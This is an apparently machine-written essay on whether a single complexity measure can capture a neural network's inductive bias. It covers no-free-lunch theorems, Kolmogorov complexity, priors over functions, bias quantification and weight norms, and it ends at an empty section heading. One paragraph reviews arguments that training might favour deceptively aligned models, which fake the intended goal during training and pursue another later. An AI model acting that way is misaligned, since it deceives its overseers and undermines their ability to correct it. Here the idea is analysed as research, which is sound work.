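# Whether a single complexity measure can capture the inductive bias of a neural network

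## Inductive bias and complexity measures

The inductive bias of a neural network is whatever makes it more likely to learn some functions than others that fit its training data equally well. Two networks with different inductive biases can both label every training example correctly but label a new input differently. Researchers often describe this bias with a complexity measure, which assigns one number to a trained network, a function or an architecture, with lower numbers meaning simpler. Dozens of these measures exist, and they do not all measure the same property.

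### Why training data leave the function open

A neural network turns an input into an output, such as an image's pixels into a label, through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually by a form of gradient descent, to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. When training stops, the network computes one particular function from inputs to outputs.

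The training examples alone do not determine which function a network learns. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take seven binary inputs and return a single 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. Suppose the network learns the right answer for 64 of the 128 inputs. The other 64 outputs can be anything, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the data perfectly. One of them is right on all the unseen inputs, one is wrong on all of them, and the great majority are right on about half. When Mingard and colleagues simulated a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit, it predicted no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

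Each further label halves the number of functions left, but it takes all 128 labels to leave only one. For photographs or text, every training set is far too small to narrow the possibilities to a single function.

Something besides the data must therefore determine how a network generalizes. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it more briefly as the factors other than the data that influence which solutions a network finds. Neither definition requires the bias to favor simplicity, so a preference for complicated functions, or for functions that ignore the left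 half of every image, would also be an inductive bias.

### No bias helps on every task

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no inductive bias is best for every task. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no tasks, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show why with an example about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the learner must predict which kinds are tasty. It has tried six, so there are four possible ways to label the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right on both bowls under one labeling, right on one bowl under two, and wrong on both under one. Its average error across the four labelings is therefore one half regardless of its method,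 so a bias that lowers error on some tasks must raise it by the same total amount on others.

The No Free Lunch theorem depends on giving every task equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this assumption is unmotivated and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They do accept a more modest lesson, that any procedure that works from data alone must have some inductive bias. How well the procedure performs depends on how well its bias matches the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this match as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry per possible target function. The learner determines one vector, and the other contains the probability of each target given the training set.

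Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks are very unlike the average task. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. A million zeros have a low K, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because even the shortest program has to store nearly the whole record. Nearly all strings are similarly hard to compress. At most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. A task drawn uniformly from all possible tasks is therefore almost certainly noise. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections and of most of the tabular datasets they tried to well below the size that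 random labels would need. If real data are this compressible, a learner that favours low K can do well on the tasks people actually have, while doing worse on tasks that almost never come up.

A bias towards simplicity does not suit every real task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks did better on some regression and tabular problems when their components favoured more complex functions. On image classification, the usual components were already close to the best.

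The same definition applies to functions, because listing a function's outputs in a fixed order of inputs turns it into a string. Each of the seven-bit functions above becomes a string of 128 bits with its own K(f). K is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can return it for every object. The combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor gives an upper bound on K, but in general nobody can verify that no shorter program exists. Experiments therefore have to use computable substitutes, which differ in the regularities they can detect.

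### Where the bias comes from

The main sources of inductive bias are the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser (the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights) and any penalty the designer adds to the loss.

Some architectures exclude functions outright. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of the convolutional network used for images, which is a fully connected network with many connections deleted and others forced to share weights. As a result, it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. An architecture can also favor some functions without excluding others, by offering many more weight settings for them. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, isolate this effect by replacing the optimizer with a hypothetical learner that draws weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the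 training data. This learner is impractical to run, but they can bound its error. If a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the target, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D errs on new inputs at a rate of at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so for small w and d this bound is much lower than one based on the number of weights. This is because a small network fits inside a large one in a huge number of ways, and those copies take up far more of the weight space than the solutions that generalize badly.

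Initial weights can matter as much as architecture. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples after meta-learning, which tunes the initial weights on many related tasks beforehand. The same architecture with ordinary random weights needed roughly 20,000 examples. In their own experiments, with 430 models of four common architectures, meta-learned initial weights shrank the differences between architectures and sometimes removed them. Every architecture did badly on tasks very different from those used for meta-learning.

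Penalties are the most visible source of inductive bias. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms and a loss that adds a penalty of γ^j·w² for the coefficient w of the j-th power, with γ greater than 1. The penalty is therefore larger for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest loss is that line, but the polynomial can still use higher powers when fitting the data requires them.

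Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser affects which solution training reaches, because a neural network's loss has many minima and different optimisers take different paths among them. Researchers had long regarded the choice of optimiser mainly as a matter of speed. A preference among solutions that fit the training data is usually called implicit regularisation when it comes from the training algorithm without an explicit penalty.

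These sources interact, and Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and varied the overall size of the random initial weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples) with a low learning rate, the network classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly at every size, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Replacing SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step for each weight, cut this spread to 4.3 percentage points. A higher learning rate combined with a penalty on the squared weights cut it to 0.3 points. They chose the low learning rate as a diagnostic, and the spread vanished with a well-tuned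 standard recipe. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to describe an architecture's bias without also stating how the network was trained.

### From weights to functions

Training changes a network's weights, but generalization depends on the function the network computes. The two are linked by the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function those weights compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

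How unevenly the map shares out the weight space is a question about the prior over functions, P(f), the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the full list of weights, p(θ) is the distribution they are drawn from, and the bracketed term equals 1 when a network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise. For a very small network, one can estimate P(f) by repeatedly drawing weights and counting how often the network computes f. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a network with seven binary inputs, using up to ten billion draws.

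A reader commenting on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online explainer of this research, worked out exact probabilities for the smallest interesting case. The network has two binary inputs, a and b, and no hidden layer, and it outputs 1 when xa + yb + z is positive, with x, y and z drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The function that always outputs 1 has probability 13/48. By symmetry, so does the function that always outputs 0, so more than half of all random draws produce a function that doesn't depend on the input. "a or b" has probability 2/48 and "a and b" has 1/48, compared with 3/48 for each function if all 16 functions of two bits were equally likely. "Exactly one of a and b" has probability 0 because no choice of weights computes it.

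P(f) describes a network before training. It applies to trained networks only if training finds each function that fits the data with probability roughly proportional to P(f). *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) states that this requires SGD to approximate Bayesian inference with P(f) as the prior. Given how much the training recipe changed test accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiment, this condition seems to need checking case by case.

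### What the measures look at

Most complexity measures exist because of the generalization gap, the difference between a network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. In the SGD runs of Das and colleagues, the gap measured in accuracy grew from about 15 percentage points to about 41, and training accuracy did not reveal the increase. A useful measure would have to capture what training accuracy misses, and there are three places to look for it.

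- **The weights.** These measures compute a size from the weight matrices, as with the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.
- **The function.** These ignore the weights and examine only inputs and outputs, as with Lempel-Ziv complexity, a stand-in for K(f) based on how well the list of outputs compresses.
- **The region around the solution.** These ask how much the weights can move before the network changes, as with local volume, the probability mass of the surrounding region in which behaviour stays nearly the same.

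*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) lists several more regional measures, including sharpness and local curvature, which researchers use to compare the solutions that different optimisers reach. Measures from different families can disagree because many weight settings compute the same function. A measure of the function gives all those settings the same score, even though a measure of the weights may score them very differently.

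### Why people want one number

The plainest reason is to predict generalization. Wilson sets out a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

R(h) is the expected loss of the trained network h on new data, R̂(h) is its training loss, Δ is the range of the loss, and K(h) is the network's Kolmogorov complexity with the architecture taken as given. K(h) is the only part of the last term not known in advance, and the size of a compressed file of the network gives an upper limit on it. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, a network with a K(h) of 10,000 bits has an expected loss at most about 0.26 above its training loss. At 1,000 bits, the limit falls to about 0.08. A network with a high K(h) may still generalize well, because the bound only limits how large the gap can be.

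People also want to compare architectures, and a measure that dependably followed the true error would help engineers choose between them. Valle Pérez and colleagues derived error bounds from P(f) that followed the true error across fully connected and convolutional networks.

The most ambitious hope is to predict which solutions training will find. If gradient descent always returned the solution that fits the training data with the lowest value of some known quantity, one could work out how a network would behave on new inputs without training it. Madhow and Wang list several candidates for that quantity, from accounts in which training prefers small weights, wide margins between classes, or flat regions of the loss. The explainer on Mingard's work also cites AI safety as a motive, because aligning a system depends on understanding how and why it works.

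Researchers dispute whether any single number can serve all these purposes, or even one of them reliably. Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which complexity measure best captures the regularities of real data. Teney and colleagues doubt that a complexity measure alone is enough, writing that complexity is "only one dimension of the inductive biases".

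## What it would mean for one number to capture a bias

A complexity measure can score a trained network, rank the functions a learner might find, or summarize a whole architecture. A measure can work well for one of these purposes and be useless for another, so checking the claim that it captures a network's bias requires knowing which purpose it is for and how well it must serve that purpose.

### Three jobs and two tests

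A single number can score a trained network, rank a function, or summarize an architecture. A score for a trained network depends on its particular weights, as the product of spectral norms does. A ranking gives each function a number that is the same whatever weights compute it, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is the usual example. A summary gives the whole architecture one number, such as the average complexity of the functions it computes with random weights.

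Each job has a weak test and a strong test. A number passes the weak test if it correlates with generalization. It passes the strong test if, once someone knows the number, nothing else about the bias improves their prediction.

| Job | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring trained networks | At equal training loss, networks with lower scores tend to have smaller generalization gaps | Networks with equal training loss and equal scores have the same expected gap, whatever their architecture or optimiser |
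| Ranking functions | Among functions that fit the data, the learner tends to find those with lower numbers, and these tend to do better on new inputs | The learner is equally likely to find any two fitting functions that have the same number |
| Summarising an architecture | Architectures with lower numbers tend to generalize better on typical tasks | Architectures with the same number, trained on the same data, give each possible answer on a new input with the same probability |

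The two-input network described earlier, which outputs 1 when xa + yb + z is positive, shows that a measure can match the overall trend in a learner's bias and still fail to predict which function it learns. Suppose the learner draws random weights until they fit the training data, and we rank each function by how many of the two inputs it depends on. Before any training data is given, each of the two constant functions has probability 13/48, each of the four functions that depend on one input has 2/48, and the ten that depend on both have 1.4/48 on average. The ranking therefore gets the trend right. Now suppose the training labels are f(00) = 0, f(01) = 1 and f(10) = 1. Only "a or b" and "exactly one of a and b" fit these labels, and they rank equally because both depend on two inputs. But the network always learns "a or b", because no choice of weights computes "exactly one of a and b".

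### Why a perfect number always exists

There is a short argument that some number passes the strong test for ranking functions, whatever the learner:

1. An inductive bias amounts to a prior over functions, P(f).
2. Every prior defines a code length for each function, −log2 P(f) bits, which is short for probable functions and long for improbable ones.
3. Anyone who knows these lengths can recover P(f), and with it every prediction the learner makes. One number per function therefore reproduces the whole bias.

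In the two-input network, each constant function gets 1.88 bits, "a or b" gets 4.58, "a and b" gets 5.58, and "exactly one of a and b" gets an infinite length because its probability is 0.

The second step is the safest, because any prior can be read as a preference for short codewords once the lengths are rounded up to whole bits (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*). *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) builds this into its definition of a complexity measure, which is any assignment of lengths whose sum of 2^(−length) over all functions is at most 1. Under that condition, at most 2^k functions can have a length of k bits or less, so a measure can't make every function simple. The step requires a countable set of functions. If a network takes real numbers as inputs, any single function may have probability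 zero, and one has to restrict the inputs or the precision before the lengths mean anything.

The first step, describing the learner by a prior, is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose f and g both fit the training data. A learner that follows a prior finds them with odds of P(f) to P(g), and those odds must be the same for every training set that both functions fit. Adding an example that f and g both get right may eliminate other functions, but it can't change the odds between these two. Nothing in gradient descent guarantees this, since an extra example changes the gradients and therefore the path through weight space, so how closely training follows the rule has to be measured. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Das and colleagues suggests that where training does behave like a prior, that prior depends on the whole training recipe and not on the architecture alone.

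The third step is true but gives less than people usually want from a single number. For functions of seven binary inputs, one number per function means a list of 2^128 numbers. A short rule that could compute this list without reference to the learner would be a discovery, but the formula −log2 P(f) only rewrites probabilities that we must already know.

The recovery also assumes a learner that samples functions in proportion to P(f). A learner that always takes the shortest function that fits the data needs a way to break ties. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses a fixed rule. In a tie, that rule determines the predictions, so it is a part of the bias that the lengths don't capture.

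The argument also helps little with the other two jobs. A trained network's code length under its own prior measures how readily the learner finds that function, not how well the function does on new data. For each architecture, the argument gives a whole ranking of functions but no way to reduce it to a single number.

### When "simple" explains nothing

Sterkenburg (2026) turns the existence argument into an objection in *Solomonoff Induction*. Since any predictor corresponds to some description length, any predictor can be said to favour simplicity. If a network strongly preferred one particular random-looking function, a code that gave that function a one-bit codeword would make it the simplest function, and the network would still have a "simplicity bias". The label therefore explains nothing until someone fixes the measure independently of the learner's preferences.

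The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, calls the empty version "trivial simplicity". If half the suspects in a town are men, "the murderer is a man" starts with a probability of one half and needs only one bit of evidence. Calling the hypothesis simple for that reason makes simple hypotheses more probable by definition. Carlsmith understands Occam's razor as a substantive claim, which could be false, that hypotheses which are simple by some independent standard are more probable.

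Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around after 18. A learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). Most people would choose f(x) = x and answer 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same three points and gives 9. The straight line comes from a smaller family if we compare the 361 lines with the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Without the intuition that lines are more natural, the two choices are formally symmetric. They conclude that "simplicity" looks like "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

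Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make a related complaint about explanations of deep learning. Classical learning theory has theorems about the simplicity of a *class* of models. If the class is limited enough, training error is probably close to true error. Newer accounts instead use "simplicity" for some property of the *individual* trained model, such as a small norm or a short description. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects those properties to good generalization, and these accounts rely on the familiar word in place of one.

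Wilson's bound, set out earlier, is only an apparent counterexample. It limits the generalization gap of an individual network with low K(h), but the same proof works for any code fixed before seeing the data. If a code gave the odd cubic a three-bit codeword and a line a ten-bit one, the cubic would have the tighter bound. The bound also does not establish whether any function with a short codeword will fit the data. That depends on how well the code suits the world, which the word "simple" was supposed to explain.

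Lempel-Ziv complexity meets the demand for independence because it can be computed without sampling any networks. The finding that P(f) tends to fall as Lempel-Ziv complexity rises could therefore have turned out otherwise, and Sterkenburg calls it interesting and possibly significant. He objects to then treating Lempel-Ziv complexity as a proxy for *the* universal measure of simplicity. He thinks the remaining work is to say which kinds of data a preference for low Lempel-Ziv complexity suits.

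### The invariance theorem and its constant

The usual defence of a universal measure is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. Let U and V be two general-purpose programming languages, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that output x in each. Then there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

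|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting it in front of the shortest program for x in V gives a program for x in U that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as the example, and points out that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

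But a researcher ranking particular functions is working with strings of limited length. The theorem covers all strings once the two languages are fixed. If we fix the string and then choose the languages, Sterkenburg notes, the difference "can be literally anything". *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to produce such a difference for any language and any string that takes a long program to print. A second language is identical to the first, except that one very short program triggers the long one, so the string is simple in that language. The paper also describes a universal machine built so that it rarely prints runs of zeros, which makes a run of zeros more complex than any other string of its length.

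Nobody would choose languages like these in practice, so it matters how much reasonable ones differ. Kolmogorov guessed, in a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), that they would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Suppose f is more complex than g by D bits in one language. Changing languages can lower f's complexity by up to c bits and raise g's by up to c, so the theorem guarantees that f still ranks as more complex only when D is greater than 2c. If c is 300 bits, D must be more than 600.

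For functions of seven binary inputs, the guarantee is useless. The output list has 128 bits, and an ordinary language can print any such list with a program not much longer than the list, so the complexities of two functions never differ by anything close to 600 bits. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a study of short binary sequences, calls this dependence on the chosen machine "a fundamental problem" at such lengths. The guarantee is more useful for large networks and datasets, where complexities can differ by many thousands of bits and such differences can survive a change of language. Two reasonable languages may also agree on short strings, but researchers have to check this by experiment.

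Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity cannot be measured absolutely and defend a relative version. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction that gives every program some weight, with more for shorter programs. They then measure program length from an "information vantage point", which is all the information a learner already has access to. On a computer with an internet connection, a short command retrieves the text of *Hamlet*, so the play has a short description. Without the connection, the description has to contain the play itself, perhaps compressed. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains information about the data.

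They also think that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal. Sterkenburg doubts that this description is very informative, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on its running time. Their proposal does require people to state what a complexity figure depends on, but to get a ranking from it for a particular network, someone would still have to specify that network's vantage point.

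The choice of measure matters a good deal in arguments that training favours deceptive AI models. A model with the intended goal and a model that fakes it to pursue another goal later can behave identically throughout training, so the inductive bias determines which one training produces. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that the deceptive model takes less code, since almost any long-term goal will do, while an aligned model has to contain the intended goal or a reliable way of locating it. He adds that a measure of computing time favours the aligned model, because the deceptive one has to keep working out why it should act as if it had the intended goal. Carlsmith distinguishes code length from the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm, and estimates on rough assumptions that the simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion. At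 one bit per parameter, as he assumes, that saving is smaller than the hundreds of bits by which code lengths might differ between reasonable programming languages, so a change of language could reverse which model counts as simpler. Such an argument needs a ranking of functions under a named measure, and evidence that training follows that ranking when the differences are this small.

### Two learners with the same average complexity

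Summarising an architecture with one number is harder than ranking functions, because the number has to compress the whole ranking. A small example shows what gets lost. Suppose a function takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and the training labels are f(00) = 0 and f(01) = 0. Four functions fit these labels, and learners A and B find them with the following probabilities.

| Function | f(10) | f(11) | Inputs it depends on | Learner A | Learner B |
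|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| x1 and not x2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If complexity is the number of inputs a function depends on, learner A has an expected complexity of 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. Learner B has the same expected complexity, since it only swaps the weights of two equally complex functions. Any other measure that scores those two functions equally also gives A and B equal averages. But the learners make different predictions. The probability that f(11) = 1 is the combined weight of "x1" and "x1 and x2", which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

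This affects how well they generalize. If the true function is "x1 and x2", A gets 60% of the two unseen inputs right on average and B gets 40%. If the true function is "x1 and not x2", the figures are reversed. Reporting the spread of complexities as well as the average wouldn't distinguish the learners, because both put the same total weight on each level of complexity.

A finer measure can separate A from B, but its average still does not determine a learner's weights. Suppose we count the word "not" as one extra unit, so that the four functions have complexities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Now A averages 1.1 and B averages 1.3. But a third learner with weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, in the order of the table, also averages 1.1, and it gives f(11) = 1 a probability of only 0.3. Four weights that sum to 1 can vary in three independent ways, and fixing one average removes only one of them. In the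 seven-input example, which leaves 2^64 functions open, it removes one of 2^64 − 1.

The weights in the table are invented, but real networks also assign different probabilities to functions that look equally complex. For example, the two-input network with random weights is twice as likely to compute "a and not b" as "a and b".

### Measuring the amount of bias

Learners A and B differ in the direction of their bias, meaning which functions they favour. Some researchers have tried to measure the amount of bias. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start from a broad space of possible models, called hypotheses, and ask how rare the good ones are among those that fit the training data:

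I = −log P(test error ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data)

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. If one in a thousand of the hypotheses that fit the data generalizes well enough, the task requires about 10 bits of inductive bias beyond what the data provide. If the learners' weights are the distribution over hypotheses and success means getting both unseen inputs right, a task whose true function is "always 0" requires 1.32 bits on top of either A or B. When the true function is "x1 and x2", the task requires 1.74 bits on top of A and 3.32 on top of B. So a difference in the direction of two learners' biases changes the number on some tasks but not on others.

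The result also depends on the space of hypotheses. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares a very broad space, built from a Gaussian kernel (a standard smoothing function), with the space of nine-layer neural networks that ordinary training produces.

| Task | Bits required, kernel space | Bits required, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
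| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new characters from one example each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

For the digits, choosing a neural network supplies most of the bias that the kernel space lacks, but for Omniglot it supplies much less. Boopathy and colleagues suggest this is because nothing in a plain network's design makes its answer depend on comparing the new character with the examples.

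The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A probability of 2^(−2568) is far too small to observe by sampling, so the method fits a curve to the test errors of sampled models and extrapolates to the target error. The estimate comes from the extreme end of that curve. The sampling in the kernel space also stopped before it fully converged, so some of the sampled functions may not fit the training data exactly. Still, the order of the tasks is the same in both spaces and agrees with the 2023 work.

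The 2024 paper also assigns bits to particular models, by calculating how much bias it would take to reach each model's published test error. Within a given task and hypothesis space, the number therefore restates accuracy. Two models with the same error get the same number of bits, even if they make their mistakes on different inputs. On MNIST, a linear classifier and the convolutional network LeNet-5 both get 0 bits, because typical networks from the comparison space did better than either. Yet their biases are very different, since a linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight, while a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image.

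Boopathy and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that their measure does not specify the form of the bias, and that different architectures may supply the same amount of bias. That is reasonable for their main purpose, comparing the difficulty of tasks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that an amount alone cannot be used to test competing explanations of how a model's bias arises. It proposes instead to write down a penalty that training might be applying implicitly and estimate the penalty's parameters from trained models.

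## Weight norms as a measure of complexity

The most direct way to score a trained network's complexity is to measure the size of its weights with a norm, which reduces a list or matrix of numbers to a single number. Most training recipes already reduce norms through weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Norms also have unusually strong theoretical support, including a proof that relates the smallest possible norm to Kolmogorov complexity.

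### Three norms of a three-weight network

Consider a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output:

f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂)

A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network has weights 3 and 4 in its first layer and 2 in its second.

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which here is √(9 + 16 + 4) ≈ 5.39. It does not depend on which layer a weight belongs to.

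A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The first layer has a single neuron, so its spectral norm is the length of its row of weights, √(9 + 16) = 5. The second layer has spectral norm 2, so the product of the spectral norms is 10.

The path norm multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the absolute values of the products. If a network has two paths, with products 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8, its path norm is 14. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, also use a version that squares the products before adding them. Taking the square root of that sum gives 10 for this network.

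### From stretching to a generalization bound

The spectral product limits how fast the output can change. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the first layer leaves them at most 5d apart, the ReLU never increases that distance, and the second layer at most doubles it, so the outputs differ by at most 10d. This network reaches the limit when the input moves from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1, and the output rises from 0 to 10. In a wider network the limit can be far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most may hardly be stretched by the next.

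We can't yet conclude much about a classifier from a limit on its rate of change, because the classifier just picks the label with the highest score. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the spectral product but doesn't change any labels. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that training makes this problem worse. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can push the usual loss towards zero only by making its outputs larger, so the norm depends mostly on how long training ran.

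Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, account for the scale of the weights by dividing a measure of their norms by the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the norm measure and the margins, so their ratio does not change. Margins alone would have the same problem, since scaling up the weights can raise them, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls the normalization critical to a valid bound.

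Their theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, for all networks and all margins γ at once:

P(wrong label) ≤ R̂_γ + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

R̂_γ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, W is the largest layer width (counting the input), and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. R is the "spectral complexity" of the network. For a plain ReLU network it is

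R = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ adds up the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all the neurons in that layer. In the three-weight network, bᵢ equals sᵢ in both layers, so the second factor is 2^(3/2) = 2.83 and R is 28.3. Because ‖X‖ grows roughly as √n, four times as much data halves the complexity term.

The proof replaces the infinite set of possible networks with a finite set of stand-ins, chosen so that every network has a stand-in with similar outputs on the training data. An approximation error made in one layer is multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. If those norms are small, fewer and coarser stand-ins are enough, and with fewer stand-ins it is less likely that one fits the training labels by luck.

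Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on AlexNet, an image network from 2012, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with real labels and again with random ones. Unlike the parameter norm, the spectral product closely followed the generalization gap. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The margins alone looked much the same for real and random labels, but the normalized margins showed that the random labels were the harder task. Weight decay made no visible difference to the normalized margins, even though it shrinks norms.

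The lower bound on the flexibility of such networks grows only with the spectral product, so the second factor in R may be partly an artifact of the proof. The analysis also does not show that SGD finds networks with large margins. Comparing one architecture on real and random labels is an easy test, and much larger comparisons of trained networks have since found less support for norm-based measures.

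### One function, many norms

Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. We can therefore multiply the first layer of the example by 10 and divide the second by 10, which gives

0.2·max(0, 30x₁ + 40x₂)

This is the same function as before, for every input.

| Measure | Weights 3, 4 and 2 | Weights 30, 40 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 5.39 | 50.0 |
| Product of spectral norms | 10 | 10 |
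| Path norm | 14 | 14 |

Multiplying one layer of a bias-free ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 can raise the parameter norm more than ninefold without changing the network's function. The product of the layers' spectral norms stays the same because the two factors of 10 cancel, but this works only when the rescaling multiplies every weight in a layer by the same factor. For example, the network max(0, x) + max(0, x) has one input and two identical hidden neurons. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to √101 × √1.01 = 10.1. The path norm stays at 2 because the path through the rescaled neuron picks up one factor of 10 and one of 1/10.

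Fixing a standard form for the weights also removes the freedom to rescale them. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses a form in which the absolute incoming weights and bias of each hidden neuron add up to 1, or to 0 if the neuron is dead. In the three-weight network, this gives incoming weights of 3/7 and 4/7 and an outgoing weight of 14, which equals the path norm. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extend path norms to networks with skip connections and pooling, and report that path norms give sharper bounds on plain layered networks than products of the layers' norms.

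Even the path norm is a measure of the weights, so it can differ between networks that compute the same function. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x) outputs 0 for every input and has a path norm of 2, while a network whose weights are all 0 computes the same function with a path norm of 0.

We can assign a single norm to a function by taking the smallest norm among all the weight settings that compute it. If we scale the first layer of the example by c and the second by 1/c, the squared parameter norm is 25c² + 4/c². Its minimum is 20, at c² = 0.4, and starting from any other rescaled version of the network would give the same minimum. The strongest theoretical results concern this minimum, which ranks functions, rather than the ordinary norm, which scores trained networks.

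### The smallest norm and the shortest program

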